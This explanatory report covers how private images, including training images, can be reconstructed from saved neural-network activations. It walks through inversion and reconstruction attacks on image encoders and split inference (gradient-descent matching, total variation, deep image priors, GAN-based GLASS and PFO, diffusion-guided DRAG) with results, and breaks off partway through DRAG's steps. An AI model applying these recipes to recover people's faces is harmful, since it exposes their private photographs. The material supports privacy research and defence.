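# What a neural network's recorded activations can reveal about private training images

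## What an activation record is and how it can involve training images

A neural network for images is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a set of numbers, combines them according to rules learned in training, and passes a new set to the next layer. An activation is the number that one unit of a layer produces for a given image. Software normally discards activations once the next layer has used them, but people keep them for several purposes. Companies store one list of numbers per photograph to search large collections quickly. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) mentions near-duplicate search and the detection of reused portraits and manipulated images. In split inference, a phone runs the first few layers of a network and sends the activations to a server, which runs the rest. Researchers also save activations to study what a network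 has learned.

The saved file is an activation record. It may cover one layer or many, and one image or millions. Because it contains no pictures, it looks safer to share than the photographs themselves. The privacy question is whether someone can work back from its numbers to the private photographs, particularly those used to train a network.

### One photograph, layer by layer

A colour photograph of a face, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, reaches the network as 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. How the network processes these numbers depends on its design.

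A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 begins by sliding 64 small filters across the picture. Each filter responds to a simple pattern, such as an edge at some angle or a patch of some colour, and produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, showing where that pattern occurs. Later layers produce more maps on coarser grids, and at the end the network averages each final map to one number.

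A vision transformer such as ViT-B/16 cuts the picture into 196 square patches and turns each patch into a list of 768 numbers, called a patch token. Each layer updates every token with information from the others. One extra token, which doesn't represent any patch, gathers information about the whole picture and supplies the final vector.

| Stage | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 150,528 numbers | 150,528 numbers |
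| Early layer | 64 feature maps of 112 × 112: 802,816 | 196 patch tokens of 768: 150,528 |
| Last layer before the final vector | 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7: 100,352 | 196 patch tokens of 768: 150,528 |
| Final vector | 2,048 | 768 |
| Class scores (1,000 classes) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An activation record can be several times larger than the photograph or a small fraction of its size. The encoder is the part of the network that turns the image into activations, and its final output vector is called the embedding. The general-purpose encoders that George and colleagues tested produced embeddings of 384 to 768 numbers.

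### What each kind of number depends on

In this report, x is an image, y is its correct label, D is the training set, and θ is the network's weights, the numbers it learns in training and keeps fixed in use.

- The weights θ depend on the whole of D. They stay the same whichever photograph a user feeds in later.
- An activation h = f(x; θ) depends on one image and on the weights.
- An embedding is also an activation, from a late layer, and depends on the same two things.
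- A gradient is the list of changes to the weights that one training step calls for. It depends on the image, its label and the weights at that moment, and it has one entry for every weight. In practice, training software usually averages it over a batch of images.

So the photograph that somebody fed in shapes an activation directly. The training set shapes it only by way of θ.

### Three ways a record can involve training images

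Private training images can stand behind an activation record in three different ways.

An activation record can involve training images if it was computed on the encoder's own training set. For example, a hospital might train a network on its patients' scans and then save the activations for those scans. Split learning routinely produces such records, because two parties train one network together and the party with the images sends activations to the other at every training step.

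(b) The vectors are the training data of a later model. A team uses a ready-made encoder to convert its private photographs to embeddings, then trains a small classifier on them. The encoder's makers never had the photographs, but anyone who publishes the embeddings is publishing a transformed copy of the photographs used to train the classifier.

(c) Someone computed the record on other images, such as public test photographs. The record could then reveal private training images only through what the weights have memorised.

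Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, use Vitaly Feldman's definition of memorisation. A training image's memorisation score is the probability that the model labels it correctly after training on the full set, minus the probability that it does so after training on the same set without that image. A score near 1 means that the model labels the image correctly only because it was in the training set. For a classifier of celebrity faces, Wen and colleagues report a score of 1.000 with 1,000 training images and 0.301 with 20,000. This definition concerns the label, and a model can memorise an image's label without anyone being able to recover the image.

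Way (c) requires even more, since the memorised detail would have to appear in the activations of a different picture. Wen and colleagues benchmark ten reconstruction attacks, which start from a model's weights, gradients or outputs, but none starts from stored activations of unrelated images. Way (c) is therefore conceivable but has little evidence behind it, and most of the danger in a released record comes from (a) and (b).

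### Inversion, reconstruction and membership

Inversion means working back from activations to the input that produced them, whether or not the network was trained on that input. It is a form of training-data reconstruction when applied to a record of type (a) or (b), because the recovered inputs are training images, whereas a record of type (c) yields the public test photographs.

An image can be private without being a training image. *DecoyFace* (2026) reviews attacks on split face recognition, where the input is a picture the device has just taken rather than a training image, and concludes that the intermediate features are enough to recover identifiable faces.

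"Model inversion" is a well-established term in the literature for something else. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an attack in which the attacker starts from a trained model and some background knowledge, and tries to produce approximations of the model's training images. Against a face classifier, the attacker usually searches for a picture that the model scores highly as "person 12". The attacker has no activations from a real photograph of person 12 to match.

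Accounts differ on how much this achieves. Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, write that it lets an adversary "fully reconstruct the training samples". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the results as images similar in meaning to the training images and says the method cannot directly reconstruct the training data. NIST's description fits the experiments better. Zhou and colleagues also say that such attacks usually recover representative examples, attributes or a subset of the training set.

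Membership inference is a narrower task, in which an attacker who already has a picture tries to find out whether the training set contained it. One simple test, which NIST describes, counts the picture as a member if the model's error on it is lower than the model's average error on training images. The answer alone can be damaging. MIT Technology Review's *AI fake-face generators can be rewound to reveal the real faces* (2021) points out that learning that someone's medical data went into a model of a disease may reveal that the person has the disease. The article also describes a looser version, in which Ryan Webster's team looked for training photographs of the same person as a generated face rather than for one exact photograph.

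Wen and colleagues describe membership inference as a decision problem and reconstruction as a search problem. In principle, an attacker with a perfect membership test could reconstruct a training set by testing every possible picture, but at 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels per colour value, there are 256 to the power of 150,528 possible pictures.

### What the attacker may hold

The weakest attacker has only the record, which consists of rows of numbers, perhaps with no indication of which network produced them. This is less common than it sounds, because a record is of little use to other people unless they know which encoder it came from. Anyone can download the weights of popular encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2, so an attacker who knows that a record came from one of these can also get the encoder.

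An attacker who has the encoder's weights has white-box access. They can compute the activations of any candidate picture, compare them with the record, and calculate how to change the candidate so that its activations move closer to the record. An attacker with query access, or black-box access, can send pictures to the encoder and read its replies. Zhou and colleagues distinguish between services that return a full list of confidence scores, only a label, or a hidden representation. The last kind is most useful to an attacker with an activation record, because the replies have the same form as the record.

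An attacker who has example pairs, each consisting of an image and its activations, can instead train a decoder, a network that turns activations back into images. Anyone with query access and a folder of pictures can make as many pairs as the service allows. An attacker without query access might still have some pairs, for example from contributing photographs to the collection and being able to find the matching rows in the record.

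An attacker may also have public images similar to the private ones. These provide an image prior, which is knowledge of what such pictures normally look like. The prior often takes the form of a generator, a network that produces realistic images from random numbers. Wen and colleagues grade this knowledge by how specific it is. "Similar" data means knowing, for example, that the private set contains human faces, while "same" data is more specific, such as images of a particular person. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) gives its attacker a typical combination of resources. The attacker is a cloud provider that runs the service as agreed but is curious about its users. It holds the activations they send, collects public faces from the internet and uses a ready-made face generator. A publisher worried about a record can keep the weights secret and refuse queries, but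 can't keep an attacker from finding other people's faces online.

### How researchers measure success

The simplest measure is pixel error. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction across all pixel values. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR = 10 · log10(1 / MSE), so a higher PSNR is better for the attacker. If every value is off by 0.1, the MSE is 0.01 and the PSNR is 20 decibels.

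Both treat a picture as a list of unrelated numbers, so moving a sharp photograph sideways by a few pixels can make its score much worse even though any viewer would still recognise it. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and equals 1 for identical pictures. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) feeds both pictures to a separate network and measures the distance between the resulting activations. A lower value means a closer match.

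These measures are weak guides to whether a person can recognise the result. Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, rebuilt images from the gradients of 14 classifiers and had five people judge each reconstruction. They then ranked the classifiers by how much they leaked, once using the judges' answers and once using each measure. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the SSIM ranking scored 0.29 against the judges' ranking, and the LPIPS ranking scored 0.40. In one example, a reconstruction that the judges could not recognise scored better on MSE, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS than one that they could.

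For faces, an attack's success can be measured with a face recogniser, which should be a different network from the one under attack. The attack succeeds if the recogniser accepts the reconstruction and the real photograph as the same person. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) reports such success rates, including an average of 85.1% for faces wearing make-up.

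The measured success of a model inversion attack depends heavily on the judge, which is usually a second classifier that the researchers trained on the same private faces as the target model. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) checked this practice in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* by showing Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model, each reconstruction next to four real photographs of the target person. For one attack, the success rate was 91% with the usual judge and 28% with Gemini as judge. Across 27 set-ups, the rate with Gemini never reached 80%.

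The attack adjusts a picture until the target classifier gives it a high score, and some of the adjustments exploit quirks of the classifier that have nothing to do with the person's face. A second classifier trained on the same data shares many of these quirks. To test this, Ho and colleagues gave the usual judge reconstructions that Gemini had rejected, and it accepted 89% of them. It accepted only 1% of ordinary photographs of strangers. On real photographs, Gemini accepted 94% of matching faces and only 4% of non-matching ones. The older kind of score is still in use, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists attack accuracy first among its standard metrics.

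### A convincing face of the wrong person

In 2020 a group at Duke University released PULSE, a program that turns a blurry image of a face into a sharp one. VICE's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem* reports that when someone gave PULSE a pixelated but still recognisable photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a sharp portrait of a white man.

PULSE was working as designed. Shrinking a photograph discards detail, so many different sharp faces shrink to nearly the same few blocks of colour. PULSE searches the faces that a generator can produce for one that fits those blocks. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, all of its candidates are invented people, and it often picked white faces for people of colour. Duke Today's *Artificial Intelligence Makes Blurry Faces Look More 60 Times Sharper* (2020) had said that the portraits might differ subtly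 from the real person, but the difference was obvious in Obama's case.

A set of activations may likewise have many pre-images, which are inputs that produce it, or many inputs that nearly produce it, and the image prior determines which one the attacker recovers. George and colleagues ran four face-reconstruction methods on embeddings from several encoders and used two face recognisers to compare the results with the real photographs. When the embeddings came from ArcFace, a network built to recognise faces, between 67% and 100% of the reconstructions passed as the right person, depending on the method. When they came from CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 or SSCD (a network for detecting copied images), between 0% and 9% did, although the methods rely on generators and decoders made to output faces.

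Even the low figures may overstate the attacker's success. George and colleagues set the recognisers' thresholds at the point where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. They say deployed systems are meant to accept a stranger only once in ten thousand to once in a million comparisons, which requires a much closer match.

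## How much of an image survives in each layer

George and colleagues tried to rebuild faces from embeddings. A record from an earlier layer usually holds more of the photograph.

### Later layers can only lose information

Suppose someone feeds a network one of eight photographs, all equally likely. Identifying the photograph takes 3 bits of information, because three yes-or-no answers can pick out one item in eight. If the first layer gives a different output for each photograph, its activations hold all 3 bits. Suppose the second layer gives one output for photographs 1 and 2, another for 3 and 4, and so on. Someone who sees only the second layer's activations gets 2 bits, and can only narrow the choice to two photographs. No later layer can tell those two apart, because it receives the same input for both.

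The general rule is the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let X be the photograph, H₁ the activations of one layer and H₂ the activations of a later layer. The mutual information I(X; H) is the number of bits by which knowing H reduces uncertainty about X, on average. Since the network computes H₂ from H₁ alone,

I(X; H₂) ≤ I(X; H₁).

Processing the recorded activations cannot add information about the photograph, and reconstructing an image from them is a form of processing. Any correct detail in an attacker's reconstruction therefore came either from the activations or from something else the attacker had, such as an image prior or a network whose training set included the same photograph.

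The inequality applies to complete layers, so the patch tokens of layer 12 in a vision transformer may hold more about a picture than the single extra token of layer 6. It also doesn't rule out a layer that loses nothing. It concerns the information present, which may be more than a particular decoder can extract, so a failed reconstruction doesn't prove that the information is gone.

### Two pixels through one layer

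In a small example, the input is a picture with two pixels, x = (3, 1), and the layer has three units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Unit | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 4 | 4 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ − x₁ | −2 | 0 |

The activation record is (4, 2, 0). Someone who knows the weights can recover both pixels from the two positive units: x₁ = (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and x₂ = (4 − 2)/2 = 1. ReLU set the third unit to 0, but its value before that was just the negative of the second unit's, so no information was lost.

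Without the third unit, ReLU can discard information needed to recover the picture. The picture (1, 3) would then produce (4, 0). We could infer from the zero that x₁ is no larger than x₂, but not how much they differ, because (0, 4) and (2, 2) also produce (4, 0). A "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.1, would produce −0.2 instead of zero and so preserve the difference.

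If the record contains only the first unit, every point on the line x₁ + x₂ = 4 is a pre-image. Having the weights doesn't narrow the choice further. An image prior might help, because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, but here it would favour (2, 2), which is wrong.

Other common operations lose information in similar ways:

- Average pooling replaces neighbouring values with their mean. For (3, 1) the mean is 2, which leaves the same line of possible pictures as the sum.
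- Max pooling keeps only the largest value, 3. The other pixel could be anything up to 3, and either pixel could be the larger one.
- Downsampling keeps values at some positions and skips the rest. The loss is smaller if the values that remain overlap with what the network skipped. ResNet-50's first layer skips every other position, but its 64 filters overlap and still produce over five times as many numbers as the picture has.
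- Averaging into one vector, as ResNet-50 does with its final feature maps, is pooling over the whole picture. The average doesn't show where in the picture a pattern occurred.

Rounding matters most when small differences in a number encode information. A single unit that computes x₁ + x₂/1000 would turn the pixel values (3, 1) into 3.001. If pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, both can be recovered from that number. Rounding 3.001 to two decimal places gives 3.00, which loses the second pixel's value.

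Some operations lose little or no information. A layer of weighted sums is reversible if it has at least as many independent outputs as inputs. The first step of ViT-B/16 turns the 768 colour values of a 16 × 16 patch into 768 numbers, so it can preserve all of them. Layer normalisation, which transformers apply throughout, shifts and rescales each token, which removes only its original mean and spread.

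### A count of numbers is not a count of information

DINOv2-B, a widely used vision transformer, cuts a 224 × 224 picture into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 256 patch tokens.

| What the file contains | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The picture, 224 × 224 in colour | 150,528 |
| 256 patch tokens of 768 numbers | 196,608 |
| One pooled vector | 768 |

The patch tokens contain more numbers than the picture, but they can't contain more information about it, and many of the numbers may largely repeat one another. *Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) gives an extreme example in which a model has 100 units that all respond to a position on a line, so its 100 activations carry a single value.

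The pooled vector is too small to preserve every possible picture exactly, but its size alone doesn't rule out recovering a photograph. At 32 bits per number, the vector has 24,576 bits, while the uncompressed picture has 1,204,224, so a great many possible pictures must share a vector. Most of those pictures are meaningless patterns of pixels, however, and the vector's size, about 3 kilobytes, is enough for a small JPEG thumbnail.

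How much of an image survives also depends on what the network was trained to keep. ArcFace's embeddings are about as long as CLIP's, but George and colleagues recovered recognisable faces from ArcFace's far more often. ArcFace is trained to keep whatever distinguishes one face from another.

Calvo-González, Saied and Fleuret (2026) measured how much the pooling method matters in *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion*. They started with 256 patch tokens of 1,024 numbers each from DINOv3-L, a newer and larger relative of DINOv2-B, and reduced them to 16 by combining each 4 × 4 block of neighbouring tokens into one. For each pooling method, they trained a decoder to rebuild the images. In "learned pooling", they trained the combination weights together with the decoder.

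| Input to the decoder | Numbers | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 tokens | 262,144 | 22.74 |
| 16 tokens, learned pooling | 16,384 | 21.45 |
| 16 tokens, average pooling | 16,384 | 16.64 |
| 16 tokens, max pooling | 16,384 | 16.22 |

Learned pooling removed fifteen-sixteenths of the numbers but lowered reconstruction quality by only 1.3 decibels. Averaging to the same file size lowered it by 6.1 decibels, which is roughly four times the squared pixel error. In a separate test, the averaged tokens were better than the learned ones for naming the object in a picture. The two methods kept different kinds of information, and which kind a file holds can't be told from its size.

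### Rebuilding pictures from encoders trained for meaning

Encoders such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2 learn to capture what a picture shows. Many researchers believed that they therefore throw away the detail needed to redraw it or, in a common phrasing, "emphasize high-level semantics while downplaying low-level details". If that were true, publishing their patch tokens would carry little risk.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested the belief in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* because they wanted to build an image generator on such encoders. An autoencoder pairs an encoder with a decoder, and engineers normally train the two together. Zheng and colleagues instead froze the weights of an already trained encoder and trained only the decoder. They call the result a representation autoencoder, or RAE.

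The researchers tried three encoders. DINOv2 learns from pictures without labels, SigLIP2 learns to match pictures with text, and MAE learns to fill in hidden patches of a picture. They kept only the patch tokens from each encoder's final layer. They trained the decoders on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with penalties for pixel errors, high LPIPS distance, and output that another network could tell apart from real photographs.

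The comparison model was SD-VAE, the standard autoencoder used in many image generators, whose encoder and decoder were built to reconstruct images. The main score was rFID, where lower is better.

| Encoder | Numbers per picture | rFID |
|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | 4,096 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP2-B | 196,608 | 0.53 |
| DINOv2-B | 196,608 | 0.49 |
| MAE-B | 196,608 | 0.16 |

All three frozen encoders beat SD-VAE. Their decoders received 48 times as many numbers, so the comparison was uneven, but the result still refutes the belief that the detail is missing. A smaller DINOv2 with half as many numbers per token scored almost as well, at 0.52. The experiment is close to what an attacker with many example pairs would do. It tested only patch tokens, so it doesn't show how much of an image survives in a single embedding.

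### Why a good rFID does not prove that a face is faithful

The letters stand for reconstruction Fréchet inception distance. To compute it, researchers feed the original pictures to Inception-v3, an image classifier, and record one vector of activations per picture. They do the same with the reconstructions. They then summarise each set of vectors by its mean m and its covariance matrix C, which describes how the entries vary together, and calculate

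rFID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The score is 0 if the two sets have the same means and covariances.

rFID compares the reconstructions with the originals as two sets, without matching each reconstruction to its own original. If a decoder shuffled the originals and returned a photograph of the wrong person every time, rFID would still be 0, because the two sets would contain the same pictures.

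Real autoencoders show a milder version of the problem. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *TokBench*, passed pictures of everyday scenes containing 17,700 faces through various autoencoders and used a face recogniser to compare each reconstructed face with the original. At 256 × 256 pixels, an autoencoder called VA-VAE had a better rFID than the one in Stable Diffusion 3.5 (6.68 against 7.11) but a much worse average face similarity (0.49 against 0.70). Shrinking the pictures to that size and enlarging them again, without an autoencoder, gave a similarity of 0.93.

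In *InsightTok*, Yue, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder with an extra penalty for differences between a face recogniser's activations on the original image and on the reconstruction. The autoencoder reached a face similarity of 0.36, compared with 0.25 for an existing system with the same rFID (0.69). Neither team tested RAEs, so these results don't show how well an RAE preserves faces.

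The original RAE looks worse by pixel error than by rFID. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists its PSNR as 18.93 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 29 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. Some of the errors are easy to see. *DecQ* (2026) reports that an RAE built on SigLIP2 sometimes kept the general impression of written text but got its colours wrong. How much low-level detail survives depends on the encoder, and *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) reports that DINOv3 keeps more of it than DINOv2 or SigLIP2.

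### Adding the earlier layers back

Singh and colleagues developed a successor, RAEv2, which uses several layers instead of only the last. In a transformer every layer has the same number of tokens and the same number of entries per token, so the layers can be added entry by entry. If z₁ to z_L are the patch tokens of an encoder's L layers, RAEv2 uses the sum of the last K:

s = z_(L−K+1) + … + z_L.

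The sum of several layers' activations has as many numbers as one layer's. The encoder stays frozen, and only the decoder needs training. With the 24-layer DINOv3-L, reconstruction improved steadily as Singh and colleagues added more layers to the sum.

| Layers in the sum | PSNR (decibels) | rFID |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 19.44 | 0.53 |
| Last 4 | 20.50 | 0.44 |
| Last 8 | 23.30 | 0.26 |
| Last 23 | 27.04 | 0.19 |

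At a PSNR of 27.04 decibels, the typical error is about 11 levels out of 255. Training the decoder on more pictures raised the PSNR further, to 29.13 decibels.

By the data processing inequality, the sum can't hold more information about the image than the earliest layer in it, because the network computes all the later layers from that one. The detail that appears at K = 23 must therefore already be present in layer 2. By the last layer, either some of that detail has been lost or it has become too hard for the decoder to extract, and the experiment doesn't show which.

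Singh and colleagues trained one simple classifier on the last layer alone and another on the 23-layer sum. The classifiers named the object correctly in 85.39% and 85.24% of test pictures, respectively. This matters when deciding whether to release a record, because two records can be the same size and equally useful for classification while one reveals far more of the photograph.

Singh and colleagues also tried placing the layers side by side and scrambling them with a fixed random matrix, which, like summing, reduced them to the size of one layer. With eight layers, the PSNR was 23.36 decibels, practically the same as for the plain sum. The decoder had learned to handle the scrambling by training on scrambled examples.

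These scores probably understate what an attacker could recover. An image generator produces slightly imperfect tokens, so its decoder needs to tolerate errors. Zheng and colleagues found that adding noise to the tokens during training improved the generated images but worsened the reconstructions, raising DINOv2-B's rFID from 0.49 to 0.57. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reports that RAEv2's decoders are also trained with such noise. An attacker only needs accurate reconstructions, so they could train a decoder without it.

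Layers can be combined more effectively than by simple addition. *HiRAE* (2026) learns how to combine all of DINOv3-L's layers, again without increasing the size of the result. On a set of 5,000 pictures, it raised the PSNR to 26.38 decibels, from 22.67 for the seven-layer version of RAEv2. It also reproduced local colours and the strokes of written text more accurately than RAEv2, which tended to distort them. Researchers who save every layer to study a network give an attacker all of this material, already separated by layer.

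### Recovery from disturbed activations

RAE decoders normally receive activations exactly as the encoder produced them. To study the effect of errors in the activations, Onoo and colleagues took 64 ImageNet photographs, computed their activations at several depths of VGG19 (an older convolutional network), DINOv2 and CLIP, and added random noise. They then searched for a picture whose activations came as close as possible to the noisy ones.

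Correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the original and disturbed activations, measures the damage. The lower layers of VGG19 still allowed close recovery of the photograph at a distance of 0.7, or a correlation of 0.3. The recovered pixels had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the originals. The lower and middle layers of DINOv2 and the lower layers of CLIP also allowed accurate recovery from heavily disturbed activations. In later layers, less disturbance was enough to prevent accurate recovery.

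Onoo and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. If 100 units carry the same value and each has an independent error of about 1, the error in their average is about 0.1. A middle layer of VGG19 produces 802,816 numbers from a picture made up of 150,528 numbers, so it has plenty of room for repetition. Photographs are also repetitive, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. When Onoo and colleagues used pictures made of random pixels, they could not recover them from disturbed activations at any layer.

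Activations in an early layer are redundant, so slight rounding or accidental corruption does little to protect the images. Redundancy also allows weak noise to be averaged out, so a publisher who adds noise deliberately needs to add enough to survive the averaging. The amount needed depends on the layer.

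## Recovering an image when the attacker has the encoder

An attacker with white-box access can run a search like that of Onoo and colleagues on a released record, without needing example pairs or training anything.

### Matching the record step by step

Let h be the record and Φ(x) the activations that the encoder computes from a picture x. The attacker looks for the picture that makes

E(x) = ‖Φ(x) − h‖² + λR(x)

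as small as possible.

The first term is the mismatch, which is the sum of the squared differences between the recorded activations and the corresponding activations of the guess. R(x) is the image prior, written as a penalty that is low for pictures that look like photographs and high for other pictures. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the mismatch.

The search uses gradient descent:

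1. Start with a guess, often random noise.
2. Run the encoder on the guess and calculate E.
3. Calculate how much E would change if each pixel value rose slightly. The resulting list, ∇E(x), is a gradient like the one used in training, but with one entry per pixel value instead of one per weight.
4. Change every pixel value slightly in the direction that lowers E: x ← x − η∇E(x), where η is the step size.
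5. Go back to step 2, and repeat hundreds or thousands of times.

The attacker needs the weights because of step 3, in which the software works backwards through the encoder, layer by layer, using every weight on the way. Unlike training, which adjusts the weights, the search keeps them fixed and changes the picture. If the record covers several layers, the attacker adds one mismatch term for each. The search works the same way on training images as on any others.

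The two-pixel picture (3, 1) shows what goes wrong without R. Suppose the record contains only the sum of the pixels, 4. Then E(x) = (x₁ + x₂ − 4)², and the gradient has the same entry for both pixels, 2(x₁ + x₂ − 4), so every step changes them by the same amount. An attacker who starts at (0, 0) ends at (2, 2), and one who starts at (3, 0) ends at (3.5, 0.5). Both answers are wrong, even though they match the record perfectly. The record doesn't depend on the difference between the pixels, so the search keeps whatever difference the first guess had.

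Adding the penalty R(x) = (x₁ − x₂)² makes the search end at (2, 2) from every starting point, but that answer is still wrong. With a real encoder, a search that starts from random noise and doesn't use R leaves much of the noise in the final image, because that noise doesn't affect the encoder's output.

### Total variation

In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied this method to an image classifier. They wanted to find out what the network retains about a picture. Their main penalty was total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

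R(x) = Σ [(x_(i,j+1) − x_(i,j))² + (x_(i+1,j) − x_(i,j))²]^(β/2).

Here x_(i,j) is the pixel in row i and column j. Random noise has a high total variation and a photo of a clear sky has a low one. With the standard exponent, β = 1, the reconstructions contained isolated bright spikes. Mahendran and Vedaldi removed them by setting β = 2, which penalises large jumps between neighbouring pixels more heavily, but this also softened real edges.

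They tested a close copy of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on 100 ImageNet photographs that it had not seen in training. They expressed the remaining mismatch as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two different photographs. For the last layer, which has 1,000 numbers, the mismatch was 8.5% with a strong penalty and 5.3% with a penalty a hundred times weaker. The weaker penalty gave a closer match but a worse picture, which barely resembled a natural image.

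The search recovered almost the original photograph from the first few layers. Reconstructions became fuzzier with depth but stayed recognisable through all the convolutional layers. From the 4,096-unit layers near the end, the search recovered parts similar to those in the photograph, but not always in the right arrangement. Some reconstructions of a flamingo contained several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. Different starting points led to different pictures, all practically equivalent to the network.

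Mahendran and Vedaldi also showed that a partial record can be enough to recover part of a photograph. When they used only the central 5 × 5 positions of a layer's feature maps, the search recovered the corresponding area.

Total variation is a weak prior, because many images with similar neighbouring pixels look nothing like photographs. A later method, the deep image prior, generates the image with a convolutional network whose weights start out random. The attacker feeds this network fixed noise and adjusts its weights, instead of the pixels, until the encoder's activations for the output image match the recorded ones. Such a network produces smooth shapes and repeated textures more readily than noise, even though it has never processed a photograph.

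*What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For an early layer of ResNet-50, the 2015 method reached a PSNR of 13.83 decibels and the deep image prior reached 25.73. Both methods started from the same recorded activations, and the untrained network used by the deep image prior contains no photographs, so the extra detail it recovered must have been in the activations. For a late convolutional layer of AlexNet, the scores were much closer, at 13.55 and 15.45 decibels.

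Researchers turned both ideas into attacks on split inference. rMLE (2019) uses total variation, and LM (2021) adds a deep image prior. Both attacks are baselines in the experiments below.

### Searching inside a face generator

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a generator that learned to make realistic pictures by competing with a second network, which tried to tell its output from real photographs. It turns a list of random numbers z, the latent code, into a picture G(z). In 2023 Li, Yang and colleagues, in *GAN You See Me?*, used a GAN called StyleGAN as the prior for an attack on split inference, which they named GLASS. The attacker adjusts the latent code instead of the pixels, to minimise

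‖Φ(G(z)) − h‖² + λR(z).

R(z) now keeps the code within the range of random numbers for which the generator works well. GLASS also retains a small total variation penalty on the picture.

A 64 × 64 colour picture has 12,288 pixel values, while StyleGAN's code z usually has 512 numbers. Searching over codes therefore involves far fewer unknowns, and nearly every candidate is a plausible face. But the generator may be unable to produce the exact face in the photograph, so GLASS has a second stage that gives the search more freedom. StyleGAN converts z into a style vector and, at this picture size, uses ten copies of it to control different parts of the generator. In the second stage, the attacker lets the ten copies vary separately.

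The attacker needs the recorded activations, the encoder's weights and a generator trained on similar pictures. Li and colleagues tested GLASS with 40 photographs and 20,000 search steps on a ResNet-18 trained to classify celebrity faces from the CelebA collection as attractive or not. Using activations recorded after the third block, GLASS reached an LPIPS of 0.140, compared with 0.298 for LM. Using those recorded after the fifth block, GLASS still produced faces similar to the originals, while rMLE and LM recovered nothing useful.

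*Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* extends the search into the generator with a method called progressive feature optimisation (PFO), which starts with a search like that of GLASS. The attacker then directly adjusts the feature maps from the generator's first block, along with the style vectors. The adjusted maps go into the second block, whose output the attacker adjusts next, and so on to the end. Early blocks control the overall face and later ones control local detail, so the search moves from coarse features to fine ones.

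With this much freedom, the generator can produce images that no latent code would give, including unrealistic ones. PFO therefore limits how far the feature maps and style vectors may move at each stage by keeping the sum of the absolute changes below a set value.

The main test used a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA faces at 64 × 64 pixels and a generator trained on CelebA photographs of other people. The table lists PSNR in decibels at three split points, where the device passes the network's activations to the server.

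| Attack | Prior | Early split | Middle split | Late split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rMLE | Total variation | 24.08 | 21.29 | 14.10 |
| LM | Deep image prior | 28.94 | 24.02 | 19.12 |
| GLASS | GAN, latent search | 29.34 | 25.48 | 20.32 |
| PFO | GAN, block by block | 33.10 | 27.43 | 21.80 |

Every method did worse at deeper splits. PFO had the best score at each one, but its lead over GLASS shrank from 3.8 decibels to 1.5. Removing the limit on movement lowered PFO's score by 0.9 decibels at the early split and by about 3 at the other two. At the middle split, PFO without the limit did no better than the same attack without the block-by-block stage. When the record contains less information, more changes to the picture leave the mismatch almost unaffected, so a search without the limit can drift further from the photograph.

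Images were harder to recover when they and the networks were larger. For 224 × 224 pixel CelebA faces and a ResNet-152, with a generator trained on a different face dataset, PFO's PSNR fell from 21.65 decibels at the early split to 16.02 at the late one. For CLIP-RN50, the convolutional version of CLIP, it ranged from 15.1 to 16.6 decibels with no steady decline. PFO's LPIPS scores on CLIP-RN50 were much better than GLASS's, at 0.150 to 0.170 against 0.368 to 0.408, so the faces looked closer to the originals than the pixel errors suggest.

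### Guided diffusion

A GAN that generates faces is of little use for recovering a street scene. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) replaced the GAN with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public image generator that can produce almost any kind of picture.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To generate a picture, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. Let z₀ be the clean compressed picture. At noise level t, the model works with

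z_t = √α_t · z₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε,

where ε is random noise and α_t is close to 1 when little noise remains. The model estimates ε from z_t. Rearranging the equation then gives an estimate of the clean picture:

ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t,

where ε̂ is the estimated noise.

DRAG uses this estimate to steer the generation towards the record:

1. Estimate the clean picture from the current noisy one and decode it to pixels.
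2. Run the encoder on it and measure the mismatch with the record.
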